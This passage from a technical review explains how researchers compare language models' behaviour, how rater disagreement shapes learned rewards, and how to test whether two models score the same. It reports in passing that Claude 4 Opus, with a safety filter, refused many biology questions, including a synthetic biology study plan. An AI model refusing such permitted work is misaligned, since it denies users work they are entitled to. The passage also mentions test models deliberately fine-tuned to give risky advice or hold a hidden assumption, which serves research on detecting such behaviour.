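The more complex method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A separate "reader" model processes both models' answers, and the method looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model then describes those features in words. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared.

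The team generated hypotheses from 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, then tested them on another 500. For each hypothesis, they measured frequency, the share of answer pairs to which it applies, and accuracy, how often it identifies the right model when it does apply. Feedback Forensics combines the same two quantities into a measure called strength, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

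Reporting accuracy and frequency separately matters for rare but serious behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned one test model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, on risky financial advice. Both methods detected its harmful advice, and the hypothesis describing it had 100 per cent accuracy but only 3.4 per cent frequency. A single strength score combining the two would be 0.034, which is easy to overlook in a long table of traits.

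Overall, the two methods' hypotheses were similar in accuracy and frequency, and AI raters found them about equally interesting. The simpler method usually gave broader descriptions. Only that method reported that the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

The methods also found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The simpler method detected more tables in the preview version, while the other detected more of the characters that form tables. A direct count showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

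Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that the researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The methods detected only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to those prompts. Methods that examine the model's internal activity might have detected it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one such approach, but presents it as a first step whose findings need rigorous checks by other means.

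### Forcing a choice between values

Ordinary prompts may not show how a model would choose between two good aims, such as following instructions and being accurate. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, created prompts that force such choices. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other, plus two variants in which the user leaned towards one value.

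In one request, the user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios after removing refusals and incomplete attempts.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request and value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated classifier then matched every answer to a point on the scale. The disagreement among a group of models M on request x is

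D(x, M) = max over v of STD(rᵢᵛ), for i in M

where rᵢᵛ is model i's score for value v, and STD is the standard deviation. The formula uses whichever of the two values divides the models more.

Suppose six models score 5 on the first value and six score 1, while all twelve score 3 on the second. The standard deviations are 2 and 0, so D is 2. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which requires at least two models to be 3 or more points apart. A single unusual model raises D much less than an even split does. If eleven models score 3 and one scores 6, D is only 0.83. When eleven models give the same score, the twelfth brings D to 1.5 or more only if it is the full 6 points away.

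The researchers selected a more varied set of 300,000 scenarios from the full collection. In more than 220,000 of these, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. Further filtering for variety left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models and 26,295 with high disagreement among OpenAI's five.

The models also tended to favour different values. Claude models put more emphasis on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency. The models did not have matched overall scores, and Claude 4 Opus wrote the scales as well as being one of the models compared. The number of disagreements also doesn't measure how often the models would disagree in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult.

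Some differences came from outside the models' own training. Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, mainly because Anthropic had deployed Opus with a separate safety filter. Opus even refused to provide a synthetic biology study plan.

### Disagreement and gaps in the Model Spec

OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how they should behave. Zhang and colleagues suspected that disagreement among these models could reveal where the document is unclear. They had three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole document and decide whether each answer complied with it. In the table, a model fails if at least two judges found its answer non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

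| Scenarios | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column would probably rise even if the rules were perfectly clear, because a more varied set of answers is more likely to include a bad one. The last column is better evidence of a problem with the document, because several different approaches all failed. Among the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, all five failed on 0.7 per cent at the lowest levels of disagreement and 9.7 per cent at the highest. Still, some requests may be so hard that models both disagree and break clear rules.

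The researchers read individual cases and found some real conflicts. For example, the Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. If a user doing research asks for risky information that the Spec doesn't specifically mention, either answering or refusing could break a rule.

Other cases showed that compliance, like an overall score, can hide differences in behaviour. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused and all five passed. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused.

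The judges often disagreed too. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges), was 0.42. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the same value. Pairs of judges agreed on an average of 72.3 per cent of answers. The judges flagged 40 per cent on average, so chance agreement would be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa would be (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

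In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 rated the resulting answer compliant because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because of the omissions. Such disagreements may point to unclear rules, as the researchers argue, but they also make the failure rates less certain. The 0.42 figure applies only to these compliance judgements, not to the reliability of the 0–6 scores.

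### How the form of the question changes the result

The values measured also depend on which answers the test allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They ranked each model's stated values by asking it which of two values was more important, and its revealed values from its choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

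When the models had to choose one option in both tests, the correlation varied widely across models. The researchers then let them answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" to the questions about stated values, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation rose for many models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This is probably because the forced choices had included many weak preferences, which added noise to the ranking.

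When the dilemmas also allowed the same neutral answers, the correlation instead fell to around zero or below for many models, because they rarely chose a side. If a model compared each pair of the 16 values once and gave a neutral answer in 95 per cent of the 120 comparisons, only six would show a preference, and ranking 16 values takes at least 15.

The apparent link between capability and consistent values also depended on the form of the question. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, more capable models tended to have more consistent values when neutral answers were allowed only for stated values (a correlation of 0.58). When every question forced a choice, there was no clear relationship (−0.2).

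A researcher could therefore use the same models and values to argue either that a model acts on its stated values or that it doesn't. Researchers should report the share of neutral answers alongside any ranking, since "it depends" may be a model's most accurate answer to a moral dilemma.

### What a sound comparison needs

Both models should answer the same prompts with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and any outside safety filters should be turned off or at least noted. The prompts must also be able to elicit the trait being measured. Everyday prompts work for estimating how common a trait is, but finding a rare or hidden trait requires targeted prompts. For example, the Persona prompts alone would not have revealed the side effects of unlearning Harry Potter.

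Researchers also need several answers from each model to the same prompt, because its answers can vary. Suppose half of a model's answers to a request score 5 for some value and the other half score 1. Two of its answers would be 4 points apart half the time, giving D = 2, which counts as high disagreement. Comparing each model with itself would show how much disagreement comes from random sampling.

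Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If two copies of the same model each answer 500 prompts once, and on half of the prompts their answers differ in how much they show a trait, the strength should be close to zero. Chance would usually put it between about −0.06 and 0.06.

Differences found by a search need to be tested on new prompts, with a correction for the number of tests. Testing a fixed list of traits also needs a correction, because 40 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce two false findings on average even if the models were identical. Feedback Forensics uses the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

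A program can count some traits, such as tokens, tables or uses of "goblin", without an AI judge. For traits that need a judge, such as politeness, researchers should use at least two AI judges from different model families and compare a sample of their verdicts with people's.

With these precautions, researchers can show that two models behave differently, but to find the cause they also need a suitable pair of models. The nearly tied DPO and PPO models that Ivison and colleagues trained on Nectar would be good candidates.

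## How disagreement among raters enters the reward

A learned reward also depends on the people who rated the answers, and they often disagree. Their judgements can vary for three reasons:

- Raters make lapses, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button.
- One person's judgement can shift between occasions. A neutral answer about a celebrity might seem balanced one day and evasive the next.
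- Some differences between people last. Raters may want different things, or may understand the question differently. For example, one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

A single rating can't show which of these is at work. Asking the same person again helps, because someone with a lasting view should give roughly the same judgement twice.

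### Raters who disagree with themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people scored answers from 21 language models. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

PRISM includes 683 pairs of near-identical items in which the same person scored both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20 per cent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs, so a few consistent raters may have supplied many of the 683.

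In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user said hello and the model offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning ratings with no real preference behind them. They classed 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as apparent mistakes and one as a real but unsettled view. The researchers classified only cases they had already found to be inconsistent, so the 57 per cent classed as non-attitudes can't be applied to PRISM's ratings as a whole.

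Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36 per cent of 673 comparisons. This overstates inconsistency, because in four of the pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29 per cent of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

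The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, so these inconsistencies did not simply cancel out. The link between consistency and higher scores may partly be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these raters produces a better reward model.

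### What pooling does

Pooling combines different raters' judgements into one label, reward or score. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always want a brief answer and 40 per cent always want a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the brief answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

The advantage would be the same if every rater chose the shorter response in 60% of pairs, or if every rater preferred brevity but chose at random in four-fifths of pairs. A reward model trained without rater identities can't distinguish these three populations.

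If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the best policy's odds of being brief are (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β). At β = 1, it is brief 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters' choices. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it is brief 98 per cent of the time. This is good if everyone wants brevity and the choices for detail were mistakes, but if 40 per cent of users always want detail, they almost never get it.

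Developers can also change the reward by filtering for agreement. Suppose three randomly chosen raters from this population judge each pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. All three favour brevity on 21.6 per cent of pairs and detail on 6.4 per cent. Brevity's reward advantage becomes ln(0.216 / 0.064) = 1.22, three times as large as before, although nobody's preferences have changed. At β = 1, the policy would be brief 77 per cent of the time. A majority vote would keep every pair and give an advantage of 0.61.

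How much raters agree on the training pairs affects how strong a preference the reward model learns, and it can also affect which preferences the model learns. Raters are more likely to agree about clear differences in quality than about matters of taste, so training only on high-agreement pairs gives the reward model fewer examples of preferences about taste.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

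With more than two answers, pooling can even reverse the majority's preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context". It includes the rater's identity, their mood and the instructions they followed. The researchers proved that standard reward learning with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule:

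BC(a) = (1 / N) · Σ p(a, b)

Here N is the number of answers, p(a, b) is the share of choices that favour answer a over answer b, and the sum runs over all N answers. An answer's Borda count is therefore its average share of wins.

This happens because, at the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, each answer's total predicted wins equal its observed wins, apart from a small correction for regularisation, which discourages extreme scores. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so the answer with more observed wins must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

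Adding a third answer to the example, a detailed one with padding, shows how this can overrule a majority. The 60 per cent who like brevity rank the answers brief, detailed, padded. The other 40 per cent rank them detailed, padded, brief.

| Answer | Against brief | Against detailed | Against padded | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
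| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

(The Borda counts include a comparison of each answer with itself, which counts as half a win.)

The brief answer beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote, but the detailed answer has the highest Borda count because every rater prefers it to the padded one. The detailed answer's Bradley–Terry reward is 0.31 higher than the brief one's. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy now gives the detailed answer about 95 per cent of the time. Adding the padded answer to the comparisons changed the policy from nearly always brief to nearly always detailed, even though no rater ranks the padded answer first.

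Raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If those who like brevity claimed to prefer the padded answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's Borda count would fall and the brief answer would come first.

Pairwise choices also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students. These students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the assistant mentions it less. Suppose leaving it out benefits each of the 80 per cent who don't need it by 1 point and harms each of the others by 10 points. The average effect is a loss of 1.2 points, but the pooled choices favour leaving it out by 80 to 20. Numerical scores could capture the size of the loss if raters used the scale in the same way.

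The analogy with voting has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce a vast range of answers, and it changes as developers collect more data.

### Which traits raters reward

Raters can disagree about individual answers and still favour similar traits on average. Findeis and colleagues measured this with Feedback Forensics, using the raters' chosen answer in place of the studied model's answer. Here, a positive strength means that raters more often chose the answer with more of the trait.

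In 10,000 English conversations from Arena, users most favoured structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). They also favoured confident statements (0.10) and slightly disfavoured answers that admitted limits or uncertainty (−0.05). A reward model trained on such choices would therefore tend to encourage confident language, although the choices don't show that users liked confidence itself.

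The researchers then used 10,000 pairs of answers from the MultiPref dataset. Each pair has two judgements from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Different people judged different parts of the dataset. The table shows the five traits on which the three kinds of judge differed most. The two figures in a range come from two separate sets of human judgements.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
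|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Concise | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

All three kinds of judge leaned the same way on these traits, experts least strongly and GPT-4 Turbo most strongly. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and the AI judge may rely on simpler rules, but a similar pattern could appear if the experts made more random choices. If GPT-4 Turbo had chosen at random on a fifth of the pairs, the strengths of its preferences would shrink to 0.30, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and −0.26, close to the experts' figures for every trait except formal language. The experts probably weren't guessing, but they would produce the same figures if they based some choices on qualities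 unrelated to these traits.

PRISM's raters, whose conversations were often about values or controversial subjects, also favoured verbose, confident and correct answers. Unlike Arena's users, they preferred politer and less casual language.

### Training on different raters' judgements

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how differences among raters affect trained models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different answers, and their ratings on the five-point scale differed 85 per cent of the time.

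Men had 18 per cent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If a woman had a 50 per cent chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45 per cent. Conservatives had 27 per cent higher odds than liberals of giving a higher emotional-awareness rating, and Black raters had 44 per cent higher odds than White raters. People aged 51 to 60 had 41 per cent lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher helpfulness rating. Raters also disagreed a lot within groups. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

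The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. They used DPO except where they compared it with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with two human experts' judgements 85 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 answers.

With equal amounts of data from each group, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' judgements scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. Conservative and Black raters had given the higher ratings, but DPO uses only which answer a group rated higher, so how generously a group rates overall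 has no direct effect. The results also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness, so a model could score lower and still suit the people whose ratings trained it.

The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect. The table shows the average change in toxicity across the seven models, compared with no fine-tuning, and the accuracy of two of them on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

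| Ratings used | Change in toxicity | MMLU, Llama 3 8B | MMLU, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 | 56.4% | 59.4% |
| Average rating | −0.229 | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 57.6% | 53.3% |
| One rater at random | −0.146 | 57.0% | 54.3% |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 | 57.0% | 51.4% |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Some of this advantage may come from having more training examples, since each answer kept about three ratings instead of one. Training only on unanimous ratings did worst, but these covered only about 15 per cent of the answers. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per answer, so the gap between them is better evidence that information about disagreement helps. But the two methods may leave different numbers of usable DPO pairs, because answers with the same label can't form a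 pair.

The number of points on the rating scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings, and the two-point version dropped neutral ratings, so it also had less data. People might rate differently if they saw only two options.

DPO and GRPO differed more. When models were trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO changed them by only 0.020 and 0.029. But every GRPO model's MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value, which suggests that GRPO barely changed the models. Different training settings might have narrowed the gap. GRPO also needs rewards for newly generated answers, but the raters had judged only stored ones.

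None of these experiments is a clear matched comparison. MMLU is the only measure of overall ability, and Ali and colleagues say that it does not evaluate what they trained the models to do. On that test, the scores of the five Llama models in the table are within 1.2 points of each other, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions, but the Qwen models' scores span 8 points. The researchers did not report how helpful the trained models' answers were, so a model may have become less toxic partly by giving less useful answers.

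### Disagreement that the data never records

Raters can express a preference only if the answers they see differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grieving user. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one, but if all the candidate replies are secular, this difference can't appear in the data.

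To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four answers to everyday prompts. The answers differed in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and in whether they emphasised security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that included only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model generated four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average.

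Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. The researchers then had an AI judge label both these varied answers and independently generated ones according to a chosen value, and trained models on the labels. Models trained with the independently generated answers expressed the value more than the original model did only about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained with the varied answers did so roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time. This held for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, so the choice of candidate answers was limiting all three methods.

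Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt. Raters also explained their choice for 44 per cent of comparisons.

Asking raters to choose a single best answer can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians rated answers to 107 prompts. Three of them judged each prompt's three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence could reasonably be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79 per cent of prompts, at least two answers each won majority approval. Choosing a single winner would discard the others, a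 loss the researchers call preference-validity compression.

The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural views than it may seem. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would still have left about 80 per cent of prompts with at least two majority-approved answers. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and some reflected different local perspectives. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A Bradley–Terry reward would normally give two equally popular answers similar scores instead of discarding one, but one could still be lost later if a low β turned a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

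### Raters' discretion

Instructions such as "choose the safer answer" also leave a lot to the rater's judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how people used this freedom in two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as respecting human rights and being helpful. The principles conflicted on only 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, and on the rest they favoured the same answer or neither.

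Even when the principles agreed on which answer was better, people chose the other one 28.9 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Some may be mistakes, but others may follow a good reason missing from the list of principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some principles. Reward models fine-tuned on HH-RLHF went against the agreed principles on 22 to 23 per cent of pairs, less often than the raters did, possibly because the models averaged out some of the raters' mistakes.

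These reward models also learned much of how people weigh conflicting principles. They ranked 14 to 21 per cent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters. Two policies trained with those rewards differed from the human order on 71 and 44 per cent of pairs, up from 69 and 39 per cent before reinforcement learning. However, Buyl and colleagues asked the policies which of two stored answers was better, so the test measures how they judge answers rather than how they write them.

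### Noise to average out or information to keep

Averaging is most justified when raters want the same thing and make independent mistakes. The mistakes then shrink the reward gaps between answers without changing their order, and more data makes that order clearer. Averaging also doesn't require several ratings per prompt, so a developer can buy one rating for each of 33,000 prompts instead of ten for each of 3,300, and the reward model learns more from the wider range of prompts. However, averaging erases lasting minority preferences, and the PluriHarms results suggest that even inconsistent ratings may be skewed in one direction.

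Preserving disagreement in the reward requires more raters per comparison. If ten people compare two responses and six prefer the first, the 95 per cent margin of error on that 60 per cent is about 30 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 370 people. Raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so collecting that many judgements is realistic for only a few prompts. Recording each rater's identity allows statistical models to combine information across prompts, but it requires storing personal data.

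A developer who keeps the disagreement can train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. They trained such a model on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. The model still identified answers on which the two aims conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide range of scores made it much less likely to score a harmful answer above a harmless one when the prompt was designed to get around a model's safety training. When raters disagree about something harmless, such as length, this penalty could favour bland answers, and adapting to each user might be better.

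Before adopting either approach, a developer could ask some raters to judge the same pairs twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. In the brevity example, two randomly chosen raters disagree 48 per cent of the time in all three populations. If the split reflects lasting preferences, the same rater will almost never reverse a choice. If it comes from lapses or shifting judgements, the same rater will reverse about 48 per cent of the time, and there is no lasting difference between raters to preserve.

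## How to tell whether two models really score the same

Differences between raters also make it harder to establish that two finished models score the same, as a matched comparison requires. A test that is too small can miss a real difference, yet researchers often treat models as tied when they find no statistically significant difference.

Suppose 65 per cent of people prefer model B to model A. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculate in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that a survey of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80 per cent of the time, but a survey of 25 only about 30 per cent of the time. This chance of detecting a real difference is the test's power. Low power also exaggerates the differences researchers find. With 25 people, the preference is significant only if at least 18 (72 per cent) choose the same model, so any significant result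 in favour of B overstates the true 65 per cent.

### Setting a margin beforehand

An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two models' scores is small enough to ignore. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. At the 5 per cent level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

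For example, if model A wins 520 of 1,000 independent votes, its win rate is 52 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. The 95 per cent interval, about 49 to 55 per cent, includes 50 per cent, so the difference isn't significant. The 90 per cent interval is 49.4 to 54.6 per cent, so the models are equivalent if the margin is 5 points either side of 50 per cent. If the margin is 3 points, the votes show neither a difference nor equivalence. The researchers need to set the margin before they see the votes, so that they can't choose one to get the result they want.

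Two models' scores can also differ detectably and still count as equivalent, if the difference is within a chosen margin. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to judge the sound quality achieved by a small model trained with reinforcement learning and by GPT-4o mini. The 90 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points, which excluded zero but lay within the chosen margin of 0.25. With a margin of 0.2, the models would not have counted as equivalent. The puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026) used a margin of 10 percentage points to compare each model's accuracy in English and Korean. Accuracy in the two languages counted as equivalent for all 12 models tested, although a separate test detected differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them.

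Narrow margins need a lot of data. If the true difference is zero, the number of independent observations needed for 80 per cent power is about

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) · s / m)²

where m is the margin and s is the standard deviation of one observation. For votes between evenly matched models, s is 0.5. A margin of 5 points then takes about 860 votes, 3 points about 2,400, and 1 point about 21,400.

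For accuracy on a shared set of questions, s is the square root of the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured this share in 1,707 comparisons between language models and versions compressed to use less memory. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. On MMLU, the typical share was 14 per cent, so a margin of 2 points would require about 3,000 questions. Singh gives a lower figure, 2,164, by using 0.84 in place of 1.282, which is correct only when just one of the two tests could fail. When the true difference is zero, either test can fail, so 2,164 questions would give a power of about 60 per cent.

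In one of Singh's experiments, two ways of compressing Qwen2.5-7B gave accuracies only 0.58 points apart on 1,000 school maths problems, but on 17.7 per cent of the answers one version was right and the other wrong. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the random sample of text used for compression could reverse which method scored higher. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none stated a margin, set in advance, within which the two would count as equal.

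### When the same people vote repeatedly

The vote counts above assume that every vote is independent. In practice, one person often gives many votes, and someone who likes model A's style will tend to choose it again. The design effect measures how much this repetition increases the variance of the win rate:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) · ρ

Here b is the number of votes per rater and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. If 50 raters gave 20 votes each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 1,000 votes then give about as much information as 345 independent votes. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, or 1.7, and the 95 per cent interval around a 52 per cent win rate widens from about 49–55 per cent to about 47–57 per cent. The 90 per cent interval reaches 56 per cent, which is outside the 5-point margin, so the models no longer pass the equivalence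 test.

Collecting more votes from the same people helps little. If the 50 raters gave 200 votes each, their 10,000 votes would be worth 478 independent ones, and further votes from them could never raise that above 500. A thousand people voting once each would provide 1,000 independent votes.

Raters may also resemble one another if they work for the same company or under similar conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where even a correlation of 0.01 within each group gives a design effect of about 3. But the paper notes that no one has directly measured this correlation among people who rate answers for training.

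Repeated prompts seem to matter less on Arena. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt barely changed the uncertainty, because Arena's users rarely submit the same prompt. Differences there were hard to detect mainly because they were small.

### Separating raters from prompts

Instead of assuming a correlation, researchers can estimate how much raters and prompts vary with a mixed-effects model:

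logit P(A preferred) = δ + uᵣ + vₚ

The logit is the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). δ (delta) is the log-odds that a typical rater prefers model A on a typical prompt. The rater effect uᵣ is how much more rater r favours A than a typical rater does, and the prompt effect vₚ is how much more raters favour A on prompt p than on a typical prompt. Both effects are modelled as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero, whose variances are estimated along with δ.

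Individual raters can have strong preferences even when δ is near zero, because opposite preferences cancel out. If δ is 0 and the rater effects have a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of raters would choose A between 27 and 73 per cent of the time on a typical prompt. One rater in 40 would choose it more than 88 per cent of the time, and another one in 40 less than 12 per cent. Large rater effects also widen the interval around δ, so an estimate near zero may come from a study that is too small to detect an overall preference.

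*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much it can matter to allow for variation between raters and prompts. Seven students of English or psychology each read 60 pairs of short stories, 20 for each comparison in the table, and chose the story they preferred in each pair. The third column shows the result of a simple calculation that treats the 140 choices in each row as independent.

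| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval, independent votes | 95% interval, mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 52–68% | 43–78% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 55–71% | 46–81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 35–51% | 27–58% |

Treating the votes as independent would have made both of GPT-5's leads significant. With the mixed-effects model, none of the three results is significant, but the intervals are far too wide to show that the models are equal. Across all 60 pairs, one reader chose the reasoning model 36.7 per cent of the time and another chose it 80 per cent of the time.

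The researchers fitted the model to six questions about the stories in each of the three comparisons. Raters varied more than story pairs in 12 of the 18 fits, and the median rater variance was 0.38. This variance corresponds to a correlation of a little under 0.1 between votes by the same rater, close to the value in the design-effect example. Seven raters are too few to estimate it precisely.

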